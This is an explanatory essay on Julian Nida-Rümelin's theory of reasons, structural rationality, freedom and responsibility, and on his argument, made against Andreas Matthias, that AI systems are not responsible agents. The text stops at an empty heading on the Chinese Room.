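# Julian Nida-Rümelin's theory of reasons and responsibility applied to artificial intelligence

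## What does Nida-Rümelin mean by acting for reasons?

Julian Nida-Rümelin is a German philosopher and professor emeritus at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich who served as minister of state for culture and media in Gerhard Schröder's first government. With the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld he wrote *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), published in English as *Digital Humanism* (2022). He claims that AI systems, now and for the foreseeable future, are not responsible for what they do, because only a being that can weigh reasons and follow them is responsible for anything. He concludes that the responsibility stays with people.

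Nida-Rümelin developed the philosophy behind that claim well before the present debate about AI. *Kritik des Konsequentialismus* appeared in 1993, four years after a thesis on the same subject, according to his list of publications, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2025). It criticizes consequentialism, the view that an action is rational or right exactly when its consequences are best. Three short books followed: *Strukturelle Rationalität* (2001), which set out an alternative, *Über menschliche Freiheit* (2005), on freedom, and *Verantwortung* (2011), on responsibility. *Eine Theorie praktischer Vernunft* (2020) brings their ideas together. The central idea in all of these books is that human beings can let reasons guide them.

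### Reasons as normative and objective

For Nida-Rümelin, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, a belief or an attitude. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020) give two examples in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI*, a working paper against treating AI systems as legal persons. If someone lies badly injured at the roadside with nobody else there to help, a passer-by has a reason to help, for example by giving first aid or calling an ambulance. If Peter has promised to help Fritz move house next weekend, he has a reason to do so. But if Peter's mother falls seriously ill and needs him that weekend, he has a weightier reason to be with her. Only another reason can outweigh a reason. Even in the extreme case of a promise to murder somebody, the content of the promise is the reason against keeping it.

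Reasons of this kind are normative. If there is such a reason for an action, a person ought to do it unless there are weightier reasons against it. An inference leads from the facts to this "ought": the victim is lying there helpless and may die or suffer lasting injury without help, so the passer-by ought to help. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin call an action rational when, all things considered, there are good reasons for it. They support this partly with linguistic evidence, since the sentence "it is rational to do this, but all things considered good reasons speak against it" baffles anyone who hears it.

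In everyday talk, "reason" also has a purely descriptive use, and Nida-Rümelin separates the two uses in an essay for Protosoziologie's *Rationalität I* (1994). A man closes a window and explains that there was a draught. A listener could doubt that this was his motive (perhaps he feared that someone was listening outside), accept the motive but deny that it was a good reason, because on so hot a day a draught is welcome, or point out that the draught came from the door. Only the first challenge concerns the man's motive. The other two concern whether anything actually counted in favour of closing the window, which is the sense of "reason" that matters for the theory.

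Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin also hold that reasons are objective. By this they mean that the statement "this is a good reason" does not translate into statements about anybody's mental states. In their view there are no subjective reasons, just as there are no subjective facts. Peter still has a reason to help on Saturday morning even if he no longer feels like it. The injured stranger's plight is still a reason for the passer-by to help, even if the passer-by has other plans or believes that accident victims deserve no help.

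Preferences still count, though. Someone who loves the sea has a reason to spend a free week on the coast that someone who hates it lacks. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin accept that two people in the same situation can have different good reasons because they prefer different things. But they deny that wanting something is enough by itself. Whether a wish gives someone a good reason depends on its content, and the standard for judging that content is not subjective.

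A defender of desire-based reasons can reply that Peter, on his lazy Saturday, still has standing desires to be reliable and to keep Fritz as a friend, and that these explain why he has a reason to turn up even when he doesn't feel like it. A better test is a Peter who cares about neither. Many people will say that even this Peter ought to turn up, but someone who thinks all reasons depend on desires will say that he has no reason to, only that others have reason to resent him. The roadside case is harder for the defender to answer, because hardly anyone thinks that indifference to a dying stranger removes the reason to help.

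In his essay for Protosoziologie, Nida-Rümelin bases his case for objectivity on judgements that people are not prepared to give up, and dismisses the project of deriving ethics from self-evident axioms. Looking outside can justify the belief that the sun is shining, and making a promise justifies keeping it about as directly. Either justification can fail, since somebody may have staged an illusion or something more serious may override the promise. Theory connects such judgements and sometimes corrects them. The essay also calls a justification objectively good if it would convince an ideally rational person. This criterion helps less than it seems to, because one would have to know which reasons are good before one could say who is ideally rational. His later position is blunter. *A Theory of Practical Reason* (2023), the English edition of the 2020 book, defends an account that is "objectivist,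 or rather realist".

### Desires, goals and consequences

The main rival is the belief-desire model, which explains an action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. In its strict form, the model holds that only desires can move anyone to act. Nida-Rümelin puts the pattern as a schema: I want x, action h is a good means to x, so I choose h. He keeps the schema, since a person who keeps a promise intends to keep it and picks a suitable means. But he rejects the usual reading, on which x must be some future state of the world that the action brings about. What a person wants can also refer to the past, to a promise given or a request received, and he argues that such commitments do not generally translate into preferences among states of the world.

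Two of his examples show this. In the first, a neighbour at dinner asks for the salt and I pass it. The complete explanation is that she asked. I would have reason to pass it even if I thought low-salt food healthier, and justifying myself by weighing up the effects would be rude, because it would treat her request as one more circumstance in my calculation. In the second, an official turns down a bribe. Bribes typically come up when both sides would gain, and in a particular case a bribe may harm no third party and make the world better on balance. The official still refuses because the duties of the office forbid it, and even starting to weigh the consequences might breach those duties.

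Nida-Rümelin's contribution to Hollis and Vossenkuhl's *Moralische Entscheidung und rationale Wahl* (1992) ends with the claim that a person's judgement that a decision is reasonable is enough to motivate them to act on it. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin add that intentions result from a process of weighing, whereas inclinations such as hunger arise without our doing anything. Defenders of the model usually reply that whatever moved the official was a desire, namely the desire to do one's duty. This reply saves the thesis that only desires motivate by making it true by definition. Nida-Rümelin makes a similar complaint about economics in the 1992 essay, where he argues that one can stretch the theory of the self-interested optimiser to accommodate almost any objection, but that the theory loses content each time.

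Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin also reject the view that rationality is the efficient pursuit of given goals, whatever those goals are. Their counterexample is the crimes of the Nazis. Even if those crimes perfectly satisfied the perpetrators' preferences, the best reasons were against committing them, so on the reasons-based account they were irrational. An obvious objection is that this confuses rationality with morality, since the crimes were evil but may have been an efficient means to evil ends. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that "irrational" is a reproach. Calling someone's conduct irrational means that they ought not to act that way, and this "ought" leaves no room for a rationality that is indifferent to moral demands.

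The reply is less convincing than the example. One can criticize a burglar for leaving fingerprints without taking any view on burglary, and people often use "irrational" in this narrow sense. They also use it in a wider sense, so ordinary usage does not settle which notion is correct. The example does show, however, that the narrow notion cannot determine what a person has most reason to do.

### Structural rationality

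Nida-Rümelin was at first a consequentialist himself. In *Structural rationality in game theory* (1998) he recalls that he "soon became a consequentialist" when he began to think about such questions, because a critical mind wants to know where a supposed duty comes from, and the pursuit of good results looks like the only respectable answer. Most objections did not persuade him because, as he tells it in the 1992 essay, he thought one could always repair the theory by adjusting what the agent values. He could not repair it for coordination between several people, a problem whose standard model is the prisoner's dilemma.

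Two people each choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers stand for how well each person fares, with the row player's number first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other person cooperates, defecting brings 4 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting brings 1 instead of 0. Defecting brings exactly one more either way, so an agent who picks the action with the best consequences defects. The other is in the same position, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. In Nida-Rümelin's own version, the numbers are years in prison. Each prisoner gets one year if neither confesses and four if both do. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets none and the one who kept silent gets five. Nida-Rümelin remarks that two prisoners who both confess will have to face the charge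 of having been unwise while they serve their four years.

He accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. His argument for cooperating, in Hollis and Vossenkuhl, first treats the two choices as a single collective action. A collective action is irrational if an alternative that is better for the group was available, and an alternative is better for the group at least when it is better for some and worse for none. Mutual defection is therefore irrational. He then argues that a person acts reasonably only if the action fits into a structure of collective behaviour that a rational person can accept. An action is therefore unreasonable if no system of rules could permit it without leading to collectively irrational results. A rule that lets everyone defect in such cases is unacceptable because it leads to payoffs of 1 and 1. This is structural rationality, the view that a single action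 is rational when it fits a larger pattern, over time or among people, that the agent has good reason to want.

"Accept" must mean more here than passing the minimal test. The outcome in which one person defects and the other cooperates, with payoffs of 4 and 0, also passes that test, because any change would leave the defector worse off. It must be excluded because the person left with 0 could not reasonably agree to it. Nida-Rümelin says that the minimal test is necessary but not sufficient, and that he favours a contract argument to supply the rest, though he does not develop it in the essay.

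The cooperator need not become an altruist, and she may still prefer 4 to 3. She cooperates because that is her part in a pattern of action that both have reason to want. In *Cooperation*, Nida-Rümelin (2019) can therefore define a cooperative action as choosing the dominated option in such a situation, the one that is worse for the chooser whatever the other does. People may also support such a pattern for reasons other than their interests. The essay in *Protosoziologie* mentions democrats who defend free speech for their political opponents. They might think the world would be better if certain people kept quiet, but they still have good reason to uphold a system that protects everyone's right to speak.

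The same essay applies the idea to one person over time. Choices that are each the best at their moment can add up to a life that serves the person's own reasons badly. For example, a student has 250 evenings before a music exam and needs to practise on about 200 of them. On every one of those evenings, staying in bed with a novel is pleasanter, and missing that one session will almost certainly not decide the exam. If she decides each evening separately, she never practises, and she fails. She has a reason to practise tonight because doing so is part of a course of action she has good reason to want. A consequentialist can accept most of this by assessing whole plans instead of single evenings, and Nida-Rümelin is closer to that position than his polemics suggest. In the 1992 essay he says that optimising consequences belongs at the centre of a theory of practical rationality, provided that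 one optimises structurally and not at isolated points. The real disagreement is over the case of two people, because neither of them can choose the whole plan.

### A change of labels?

An economist may object that this account merely relabels preferences. If the cooperator cares about patterns, her preferences can include them, and she then maximises like everybody else. In 1974 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a proposal of this sort, suggesting that preferences be ranked morally by whether people who acted on them would reach the cooperative outcome. His examples include people who like cooperating best as long as the other person does too, and people who prefer to cooperate whatever the other does.

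Nida-Rümelin spends most of the 1992 essay on Sen's advice. If Sen means that people should acquire new preferences, the dilemma disappears rather than being solved, because the two people no longer have the preferences that created it. If he means that they should act as if they had new preferences, he might as well tell them directly to do their part in the better collective action. The remaining option is to distinguish a person's interests from the preferences they have after taking moral considerations into account. Nida-Rümelin examines this option by working through all 24 ways of ranking the four outcomes, assuming that both people rank them alike from their own side. The results are awkward for Sen. Two masochists, who most want the outcome that is worst for themselves, are certain to cooperate, while two people with a strong sense of justice, who prefer any equal outcome to any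 unequal one, may both defect. Whether preferences lead to cooperation is therefore a poor guide to their moral quality.

This is a good argument against Sen, but the objector can still appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if a person's preferences are complete, transitive and consistent across gambles, her choices maximise a numerical function. Nida-Rümelin grants the theorem and finds the axioms plausible, but he denies that anything about why she chooses as she does follows from the function. Someone who acted purely on Kant's moral law might satisfy every axiom, and an observer could then calculate her "utility", even though she was not motivated to maximise it. In *Cooperation and (structural) Rationality* (2013) he goes further and holds that structural rationality is compatible with Bayesianism, the theory of decision that works with subjective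 probabilities. Nida-Rümelin (2004) similarly argues that acting from duty fits a coherentist account of rational choice, which requires only that preferences be coherent, but not a consequentialist one.

Nida-Rümelin accepts the redescription but disputes what it explains. I think that is the right reply, but it means that if the two theories can fit the same behaviour, no observed choice will decide between them. The case for structural rationality then has to rest on the reasons people give and accept, as in the examples of the salt and the bribe.

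### The exposed cooperator

The other objection is practical. Whoever cooperates with a defector gets 0, or five years in prison, so a theory that recommends this seems to leave people open to exploitation. Considering probabilities does little to answer the objection. If the other person cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* on average and defecting 1 + 3*p*, so cooperating yields exactly one point less whatever *p* is. But a higher *p* makes it more likely that cooperating will bring about the pattern that gave one a reason to cooperate. Above *p* = 1/3, a cooperator can at least expect more on average than the 1 point that mutual defection would bring.

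Nida-Rümelin shows that cooperating can be rational, but he offers no threshold of this kind. He concedes in Protosoziologie that it would be wrong to prescribe cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, and he calls the question of when cooperative reasons should prevail difficult. His general account of reasons suggests that a cooperative reason, like a promise, holds unless something weightier opposes it. Good evidence that the other side will defect could be weightier, as the mother's illness was for Peter. That would protect the cooperator from obvious exploitation, but the theory would still give people no answer when they most want one, which is when they know little about the other person and the loss would be severe.

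That gap does not undermine the account of reasons, which depends on only part of the theory of structural rationality. The passer-by's reason to help the injured stranger does not depend on game theory, but Peter's reason to keep his promise needs some support from structural rationality. If every rational action had to have the best consequences on its own, a promise would be just one more fact in the calculation, and it would stop binding Peter whenever breaking it had slightly better consequences. Nida-Rümelin therefore needs the theory's negative claim, that an action can be rational without being the best choice on its own. He also relies on it later when he contrasts people with machines built to optimise. The positive claim, that rationality consists in fitting a pattern one has reason to want, explains how very different reasons might cohere in one life or one society. He could give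 up the positive claim, and even concede that a stranger in a one-off dilemma should defect, and still hold that reasons are objective and that people act by weighing them.

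## Why does he tie responsibility to reasons and freedom?

A being that acts for reasons can also be responsible for what it does. Nida-Rümelin devoted *Verantwortung* (2011) to this connection. In their working paper, Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin restate the book's central thesis that we are responsible for exactly those things for which we have reasons. The thesis applies most obviously to actions, but it also covers beliefs about facts, beliefs about what one ought to do, and emotional attitudes such as hatred.

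The thesis relies on the descriptive use of "reason", the one at issue when a listener doubts that the man closed his window because of the draught. If "having reasons" meant having good reasons, people would escape responsibility whenever they acted badly. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin say that anyone who acts has some reason, though not always a good one, and that she had it even if an accident later erases her memory of it.

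Nida-Rümelin also extends responsibility to emotions, which is more surprising. In *Freiheit und Kausalität*, a lecture he gave in Berlin in 2007, he gives the example of contempt for people of another skin colour or religion. There is no good reason for such contempt, so a person can be criticized for feeling it as well as for acting on it. He admits that in everyday life we often confine responsibility to conduct, and he thinks courts are right to do so. We expect people to drop a belief when the evidence goes against it, even though nobody chooses their beliefs at will, so the fact that nobody chooses their feelings does not by itself rule out responsibility for them. We expect people to have reasons for hatred too, and are baffled when someone who hates a colleague cannot say why. Phobias are different, because a fear of spiders often survives full knowledge that the spider is harmless,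 and it would be odd to hold anyone responsible for such a fear.

In *On the concept of responsibility* (2014), Nida-Rümelin argues that a person is responsible for an action together with the probabilities of its possible consequences, but not separately for the consequences. Suppose two drivers race through a village at the same speed, and one hits a child who runs into the road. Both took the same risk, so on this view both are responsible for the same thing. Many people would blame the driver who hit the child more than the other driver, and Nida-Rümelin has to attribute that difference to luck.

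The word "exactly" in the thesis makes negligence hard to explain. A nurse who forgets a patient's medicine had no reason for forgetting it, yet we blame her. In the wider formulation from the 2007 lecture, people are responsible for what was under their control, meaning what they could weigh reasons about with the necessary information. This version is easier to defend because the nurse could have thought about the medicine but did not.

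### Action and behaviour

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin compare two cases in which a bus brakes hard and a passenger falls on the man next to her. In the first, she loses her balance and injures him. In the second, she lets herself fall, and he suffers the same kind of injury. Only in the second case does she act. If she loses her balance, a causal explanation is enough, and nobody reproaches her. If she lets herself fall, the man will want a reason that might justify what she did, for example that she was dodging a falling suitcase. An account of the forces acting on her body would not answer him. People can justify, and need to justify, only what others can hold them responsible for.

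Her intention makes the difference, and it has to control the movement as well as precede it. Nida-Rümelin illustrates this in the lecture with a man who has decided to stand up. If a neurologist then makes him rise by contracting his muscles, and his own decision plays no part, the man will be astonished and deny that this was his action.

Intention alone does not make an agent responsible. A dog that jumps on a passenger does so on purpose in some sense, but nobody asks it to justify this. Nida-Rümelin therefore also requires the ability to weigh reasons.

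### Reason, freedom, responsibility

Nida-Rümelin's definitions of reason, freedom and responsibility build on one another. bidt, the Bavarian research institute that published the working paper, gives them in English too. Reason is the capacity to weigh appropriately the reasons for and against actions, beliefs and attitudes. Freedom is the possibility of following the reasons one finds better in this weighing. Responsibility presupposes freedom and extends only as far as it does. He regards the three as aspects of a single capacity, and he calls living by it authorship, meaning that people author their own lives.

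Freedom in this sense requires the ability to follow the better reasons, as well as the absence of obstacles. A severely addicted man may be free of outside interference and see clearly that the better reasons are against taking the drug. If he cannot follow them, he is not free, and his responsibility is reduced accordingly.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin also say that a free person is guided by the reasons she has found by deliberation. Taken strictly, this would excuse everyone who acts against their better judgement. Someone who stays in bed when she knows she should get up is not following the better reasons, but she could, and we hold her responsible for that. His theory therefore needs the definition of freedom in terms of what a person is able to do.

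### Can anything fix a decision in advance?

The definitions leave open whether people have this freedom. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin try to settle part of the question by analysing what a decision is. Deliberation ends in a decision, which the action then carries out. Something must be left to decide until deliberation ends, so if the content of a supposed decision was already fixed, it was not a decision. They conclude that decisions are necessarily free.

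*Gründe, Normativität und Determinismus* (Rosenthal 2011) uses "determinism" to mean that there are no real alternatives, for instance because sufficient causes of an event exist before it happens. Compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if determinism is true, will say that the argument confuses two ways in which a matter can be open. Suppose a woman spends a week choosing between a job in Hamburg and one in Munich, and takes the Hamburg job. Earlier causes may have made this inevitable without her knowing it, but she still had to work out which job the reasons favoured. If she had discovered that the Munich job paid twice as much, she would have taken it, so the causes worked through her deliberation. The concept of a decision requires that the outcome depend on what she thinks, but her thinking can itself have earlier causes. According to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free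 Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, even Pereboom, who is sceptical about free will, holds that people can deliberate rationally while believing that causes determine their actions.

In the lecture, Nida-Rümelin discusses a related view from the physicist Max Planck, that science could in principle explain all human behaviour from the outside and only the person acting lacks the information to do so. Nida-Rümelin asks why she, of all people, should lack the essential information about herself. One of his footnotes suggests an answer. People who hear that causes determine everything they do like to challenge the speaker to predict whether they will stay seated, and then do the opposite. He grants that this does not refute determinism, because the announced prediction is one of the circumstances that determine what they do. An observer can avoid this effect by keeping the prediction secret,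 but a person who predicts her own action knows the prediction and can react to it. So even if determinism is true, she cannot treat her decision as settled while she is still making it.

The argument from the concept of a decision therefore fails against determinism. His lecture also contains a better argument, which comes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world before humans existed together fix what we will do tomorrow. We have no control over the laws or that distant past, so we have no control over what we will do tomorrow either. This argument does not depend on what anybody knows. Compatibilists usually answer that "she could have done otherwise" only means that she would have done otherwise if, say, she had wanted to or had seen different reasons. That can be true of the woman with the two job offers even in a deterministic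 world. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, finds such a conditional reading too weak for an account of free will, although he calls his own position compatibilist.

### Frankfurt's cases

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the assumption that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In Nida-Rümelin's version, a neurophysiologist has put a sensor into the brain of a voter choosing between Bush and Gore. If the sensor shows that the voter means to choose Gore, the scientist will trigger brain activity that makes him tick Bush. The voter chooses Bush by himself, and the scientist does nothing. The voter could not have voted for Gore, yet he seems fully responsible for his vote. Semi-compatibilists conclude that people can be responsible under determinism, whether or not they can be free.

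Nida-Rümelin asks when the scientist would step in. If the scientist waits until the voter has weighed the candidates and made up his mind, the voter is responsible because he was free to decide for Gore, even though he could not have carried out that decision. If the scientist steps in while the voter is still deliberating, the voter's reasons cannot take effect. The vote is then the scientist's doing, and the voter is not responsible for it. Nida-Rümelin concludes that there is no responsibility without alternatives. He adds that we can blame people for not attempting something that was in fact impossible. If a woman hears a child calling from behind a door and does not know that it is locked, we cannot blame her for failing to open it, but we can blame her for not trying the handle.

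This answer works for the scientist who waits, but it is inadequate for the one who would intervene early, because in Frankfurt's story nobody actually intervenes. The voter decides on Bush through his own deliberation, and an unused device in his head does not seem to make him any less responsible. Nida-Rümelin would do better to ask how the scientist could know in time what the voter will decide. The scientist would have to rely on some sign that appears before the decision. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, the voter can still choose Gore, so he has an alternative. If it does, something has already determined the decision, and the two sides disagree about whether people can be responsible under those conditions. So Frankfurt's case does not refute the demand for alternatives, but Nida-Rümelin's reply does not establish it either.

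### Physics and chance

If responsibility requires real alternatives, it also requires determinism to be false. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin point out that modern physics is probabilistic, and they say that even Newton's mechanics was not fully deterministic. In the lecture, Nida-Rümelin imagines a perfect small ball lying exactly on top of a perfect larger one. He says the small ball may stay there or roll off in any direction, and classical physics does not determine which.

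The example is wrong as it stands. For a ball at rest exactly at the top of a sphere, Newton's equations have only one solution, in which the ball stays there. The philosopher of science John Norton found a shape that does work, a dome on which a ball's acceleration away from the top equals the square root of its distance from the top. Newton's equations allow a ball at rest on top of this dome to stay there forever or to start rolling at any moment.

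Even a good example of this kind would not be an example of freedom, because chance gives nobody control. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin themselves mention that pure chance governs when the next atom in a radioactive sample will decay, and that this does not make the atom autonomous. In *Compatibilistic Visions*, Rinofner-Kreidl describes how the philosopher Michael Pauen uses this point against indeterminism. He argues that indeterminism makes it an accident whether a person's actions match her wants and beliefs. If all the woman's reasons favoured Hamburg and a random event in her brain sent her to Munich, we would think something had gone wrong with her.

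Nida-Rümelin does not equate freedom with chance. In the lecture he holds that freedom lies in the fact that reasons make a difference which a purely scientific description of the world does not capture. To explain how they make it, he uses an account of causes by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. On this account, C is at first sight a cause of E if

P(E | H) < P(E | H and C),

where H is the background theory. Peter's promise makes it more likely that he will turn up to help Fritz. The condition is not sufficient, because a falling barometer also makes rain more likely without causing it. One can rule out the barometer by jamming it and seeing that it rains anyway. Reasons do better in a comparable test, since Peter is less likely to turn up if Fritz releases him from the promise.

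But this account does not require indeterminism. Nida-Rümelin calls its concept of cause epistemic, meaning that the probabilities depend on what one knows. A promise could raise a probability in that sense even if earlier causes determined everything. Indeterministic physics removes one objection to freedom, but it does not help explain how reasons guide anyone.

### A libertarian-compatibilist hybrid

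Nida-Rümelin labelled his position in the title of a 2019 paper in the Archiv für Rechts- und Sozialphilosophie, *The Reasons Account of Free Will. A Libertarian-Compatibilist Hybrid*. As Keil explains in *Besteht libertarische Freiheit darin, beste Gründe in den Wind zu schlagen?*, libertarians in this debate believe that free will is incompatible with determinism, that determinism is false and that freedom is real. One cannot simply add compatibilism to this view, because compatibilists believe that free will is compatible with determinism.

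In the 2007 lecture, Nida-Rümelin had already distinguished two kinds of determinism. His view of freedom is incompatible with a determinism in which physical states and natural laws alone fix everything, but he considers it compatible with one that counts reasons among the causes. He remains agnostic about whether freedom and determinism can go together. He compares the role of reasons with that of biology. Physics might explain every movement of a running horse, but a description that left out biology would still be incomplete.

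The horse example helps compatibilists more than it helps Nida-Rümelin. If a complete physical explanation leaves room for biology, it should leave room for reasons too, and then physical determinism would be no threat to reasons. Van Inwagen's argument is also a problem for him, because it applies to laws of every kind. If the distant past and the laws fix what Peter does on Saturday, it does not help Peter that some of the laws are about reasons. Nida-Rümelin therefore cannot rely on this argument and also leave room for a determinism that includes reasons. He would lose less by giving up the argument, since he defines freedom as the possibility of following the better reasons, without mentioning undetermined alternatives.

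### If humans are not free

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin also consider the suspicion that people are only more complex robots who imagine that they weigh reasons. They put the burden of proof on those who believe this, because people believe so deeply that they are free. Pointing out that evolution could have favoured this belief even if it were false does not meet that burden, they say, since a useful belief may still be true. They are right, but the evolutionary point still weakens their case, because if people would believe they were free either way, the depth of the belief is no evidence that it is true.

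Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin concede that if humans turned out to lack this kind of reason and freedom, people would have to stop regarding themselves as morally responsible. How we should regard machines would not change, and neither humans nor machines would be responsible for what they do. Beckermann reports in *Freier Wille* that Gerhard Roth and Wolf Singer, who deny free will, want to fundamentally rethink punishment. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin are more cautious, saying that criminal law would not necessarily have to abandon the principle of guilt. Pereboom doubts free will but keeps a forward-looking kind of moral responsibility, so someone who shares his view could hold that unfree people remain responsible in a weaker sense than Nida-Rümelin means.

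If humans prove to be unfree, Nida-Rümelin could still deny that AI systems are responsible, but he would have to give up his claim that the responsibility always lies with some person, because nobody would be responsible for anything.

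## Why does he deny that AI systems can be responsible agents?

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin direct much of their working paper against Andreas Matthias, who thinks that some machines already qualify as responsible. In *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* ("Automata as Bearers of Rights"), Matthias proposes making certain learning machines themselves liable, under both civil and criminal law, for harm they cause. One of his examples is a lift that uses a neural network to learn how people move around a building. Because the lift keeps changing its own rules while in service, nobody can fully predict what it will do, and Matthias thinks it would be wrong to hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible.

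Matthias sets five conditions for legal responsibility. The three main ones are having intentions, being responsive to reasons, and having second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He believes even a chess program meets them, though he admits a chessboard is a very restricted world. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin answer that the conditions as Matthias reads them are too weak to establish responsibility, and that AI will not meet them on a strict reading in the foreseeable future.

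### Matthias's chess program

On intentions, Matthias follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals if that is the simplest way to predict its behaviour correctly. Nobody can follow a chess program's calculations branch by branch, so spectators say that it wants to occupy e6 or to get its king out of the line of fire. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin object that we may need this vocabulary only because our intellects are limited, and a cleverer observer might manage without it. They also doubt that we need it at all. People say that a thermostat "notices" when a room is warm, but nobody takes this literally. We can understand Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, as a device that makes whichever moves serve the goal people gave it, which is to win.

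Dennett could reply that asking which moves serve the goal of winning is the method he recommends, so Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin still rely on it. Their stronger point is that the goal came from the designers.

Matthias requires an agent to be able to recognise reasons for and against an action and to change its plans when the reasons are convincing. A chess program seems to do this when it drops a planned move because it would lose the queen. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that the program's moves fit good reasons only because people built, programmed and trained it that way, and that we would blame those people if it played badly. In their sense, an agent responds to a reason only if it has weighed the reason and adopted it as its own.

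Their reply on second-order desires is the most convincing. The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt, who describes an addict who wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt calls a creature that does not care which of its desires it acts on a "wanton". Matthias compares a single chess move, such as pawn to e4, to the object of a first-order desire, and the choice between whole sequences of moves to a second-order desire. But this confuses evaluating a desire with finding a means to an end. Someone who wants to get from Munich to Hamburg as fast as possible, and therefore wants to take a direct flight, has two desires, but neither is about a desire. A chess program is at best a wanton, because it never considers whether it should want to win.

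### Whose reasons?

Matthias, again following Dennett, answers the objection that a machine's goals come from outside by saying that ours do too, because evolution built us to secure the future of our genes. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that if evolution had programmed our intentions the way people program a chess computer, we should stop regarding ourselves as having intentions. They also reject the comparison because programmers put the goal of winning into a machine that had no goals, whereas evolution favoured intentions, or rudimentary forms of them, that living things already had.

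This contrast fits a conventional chess program better than a neural network. Training typically starts from random settings and reinforces whatever scores well, which looks more like selection than like inserting a finished goal. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly by playing against itself. They point out that people still have to decide in advance which results count as good. That does distinguish training from evolution, which has no designer with aims.

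The fact that an AI system's goals come from outside does not distinguish training from upbringing. Suppose two parents decide that their daughter will be a pianist. They choose her teachers and praise her practice, and at thirty she is a pianist who loves her work. Her parents deliberately gave her this goal, but her reasons for playing are still her own. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, following Aristotle, explain this by saying that character depends on decisions as well as on habit and education, so people help to form their own characters. The pianist's reasons are hers because she could have examined what her parents taught her and given it up.

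This is a good account of what makes reasons one's own, but it makes their origin irrelevant. A machine would then fail to qualify because it could not question its goals, not because people gave it those goals. A chess program plainly cannot question its goal, but whether other systems can needs to be investigated.

### The nurse who becomes a gardener

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin call the missing ability strong autonomy, the capacity to set one's own overall goals by deliberation and act on them. A weakly autonomous system chooses only the means to an overall goal that someone else has set. In their example, Georg has worked contentedly as a nurse for several years. The failings of the health system begin to bother him, so he decides to make his hobby his job and retrains as a gardener. A care robot may nurse very well, and people may reprogram it for gardening or even let it learn gardening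 unsupervised, but it will not decide by itself to take up a new occupation.

Being unpredictable would not make the robot autonomous. People who have lived together for years can often predict each other's reactions without being any less autonomous. Nobody can predict exactly when Vesuvius will next erupt, but it has no autonomy even in the weak sense. So Matthias's lift does not become responsible when its operators cannot predict what it will do.

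The line between strong and weak autonomy is harder to draw than the example suggests. One could say that Georg always wanted satisfying work and merely found a better way to get it. Then he is only weakly autonomous, unless he also chose to want satisfying work. A robot told to do whatever is most useful might also switch from nursing to gardening without setting itself a new overall goal. Nida-Rümelin can answer that Georg's reasons do not all serve one highest goal. Georg has to weigh his obligations to his patients, his grievance against the health system and his love of plants. In the 2023 bidt interview, Nida-Rümelin says that we cannot avoid this weighing by applying an ethical "meta-principle".

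Machines, in his view, do have one highest goal. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that a software engineer has two "setscrews", one for values and one for probabilities. For each possible action *a*, the system adds up the values *u* of the possible outcomes *o*, each multiplied by its probability,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*),

and takes the action with the highest total. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot finds a detective and a girl trapped in two sinking cars. It gives the detective a 45 per cent chance of survival and the girl 11 per cent, so if each life counts as 1, it compares 0.45 with 0.11 and rescues the detective. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld object to trading lives against each other at all. Doctors must try to save an injured motorcyclist even if his organs would save several other patients.

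This is a fair criticism of a machine that only counts lives. But an engineer can make the values depend on what kind of act the machine performs, and rate abandoning a patient so low that no number of donated organs makes up for it. Nida-Rümelin grants that someone who acts purely on Kant's moral law may choose as if maximising a function, so maximising a function does not make a machine a consequentialist. Also, a neural network trained by optimisation need not calculate expected values when it runs.

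Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that moral dilemmas reveal a deeper limit of AI systems. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp officer forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. They argue that digital computers are Turing machines (simple idealised computers that read and write symbols by fixed rules), which always deliver unambiguous results and so cannot be a model of practical reason. But Sophie's choice is unambiguous too, since she saves her son. It is a dilemma because her obligation to the other child persists and she feels guilty for the rest of her life. A program could record that an obligation persists after it has acted, though as far as anyone knows it could not feel guilt.

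Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that computers lack moral judgement because they have no feelings or empathy. This adds a condition to the theory, which defines reason, freedom and responsibility only in terms of weighing and following reasons. In *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin calls deliberation the specifically human ability and says that we share fear, joy, pleasure and pain with many other species. If a machine could weigh reasons without feeling anything, he would have to explain why feeling matters for responsibility.

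### The Chinese Room

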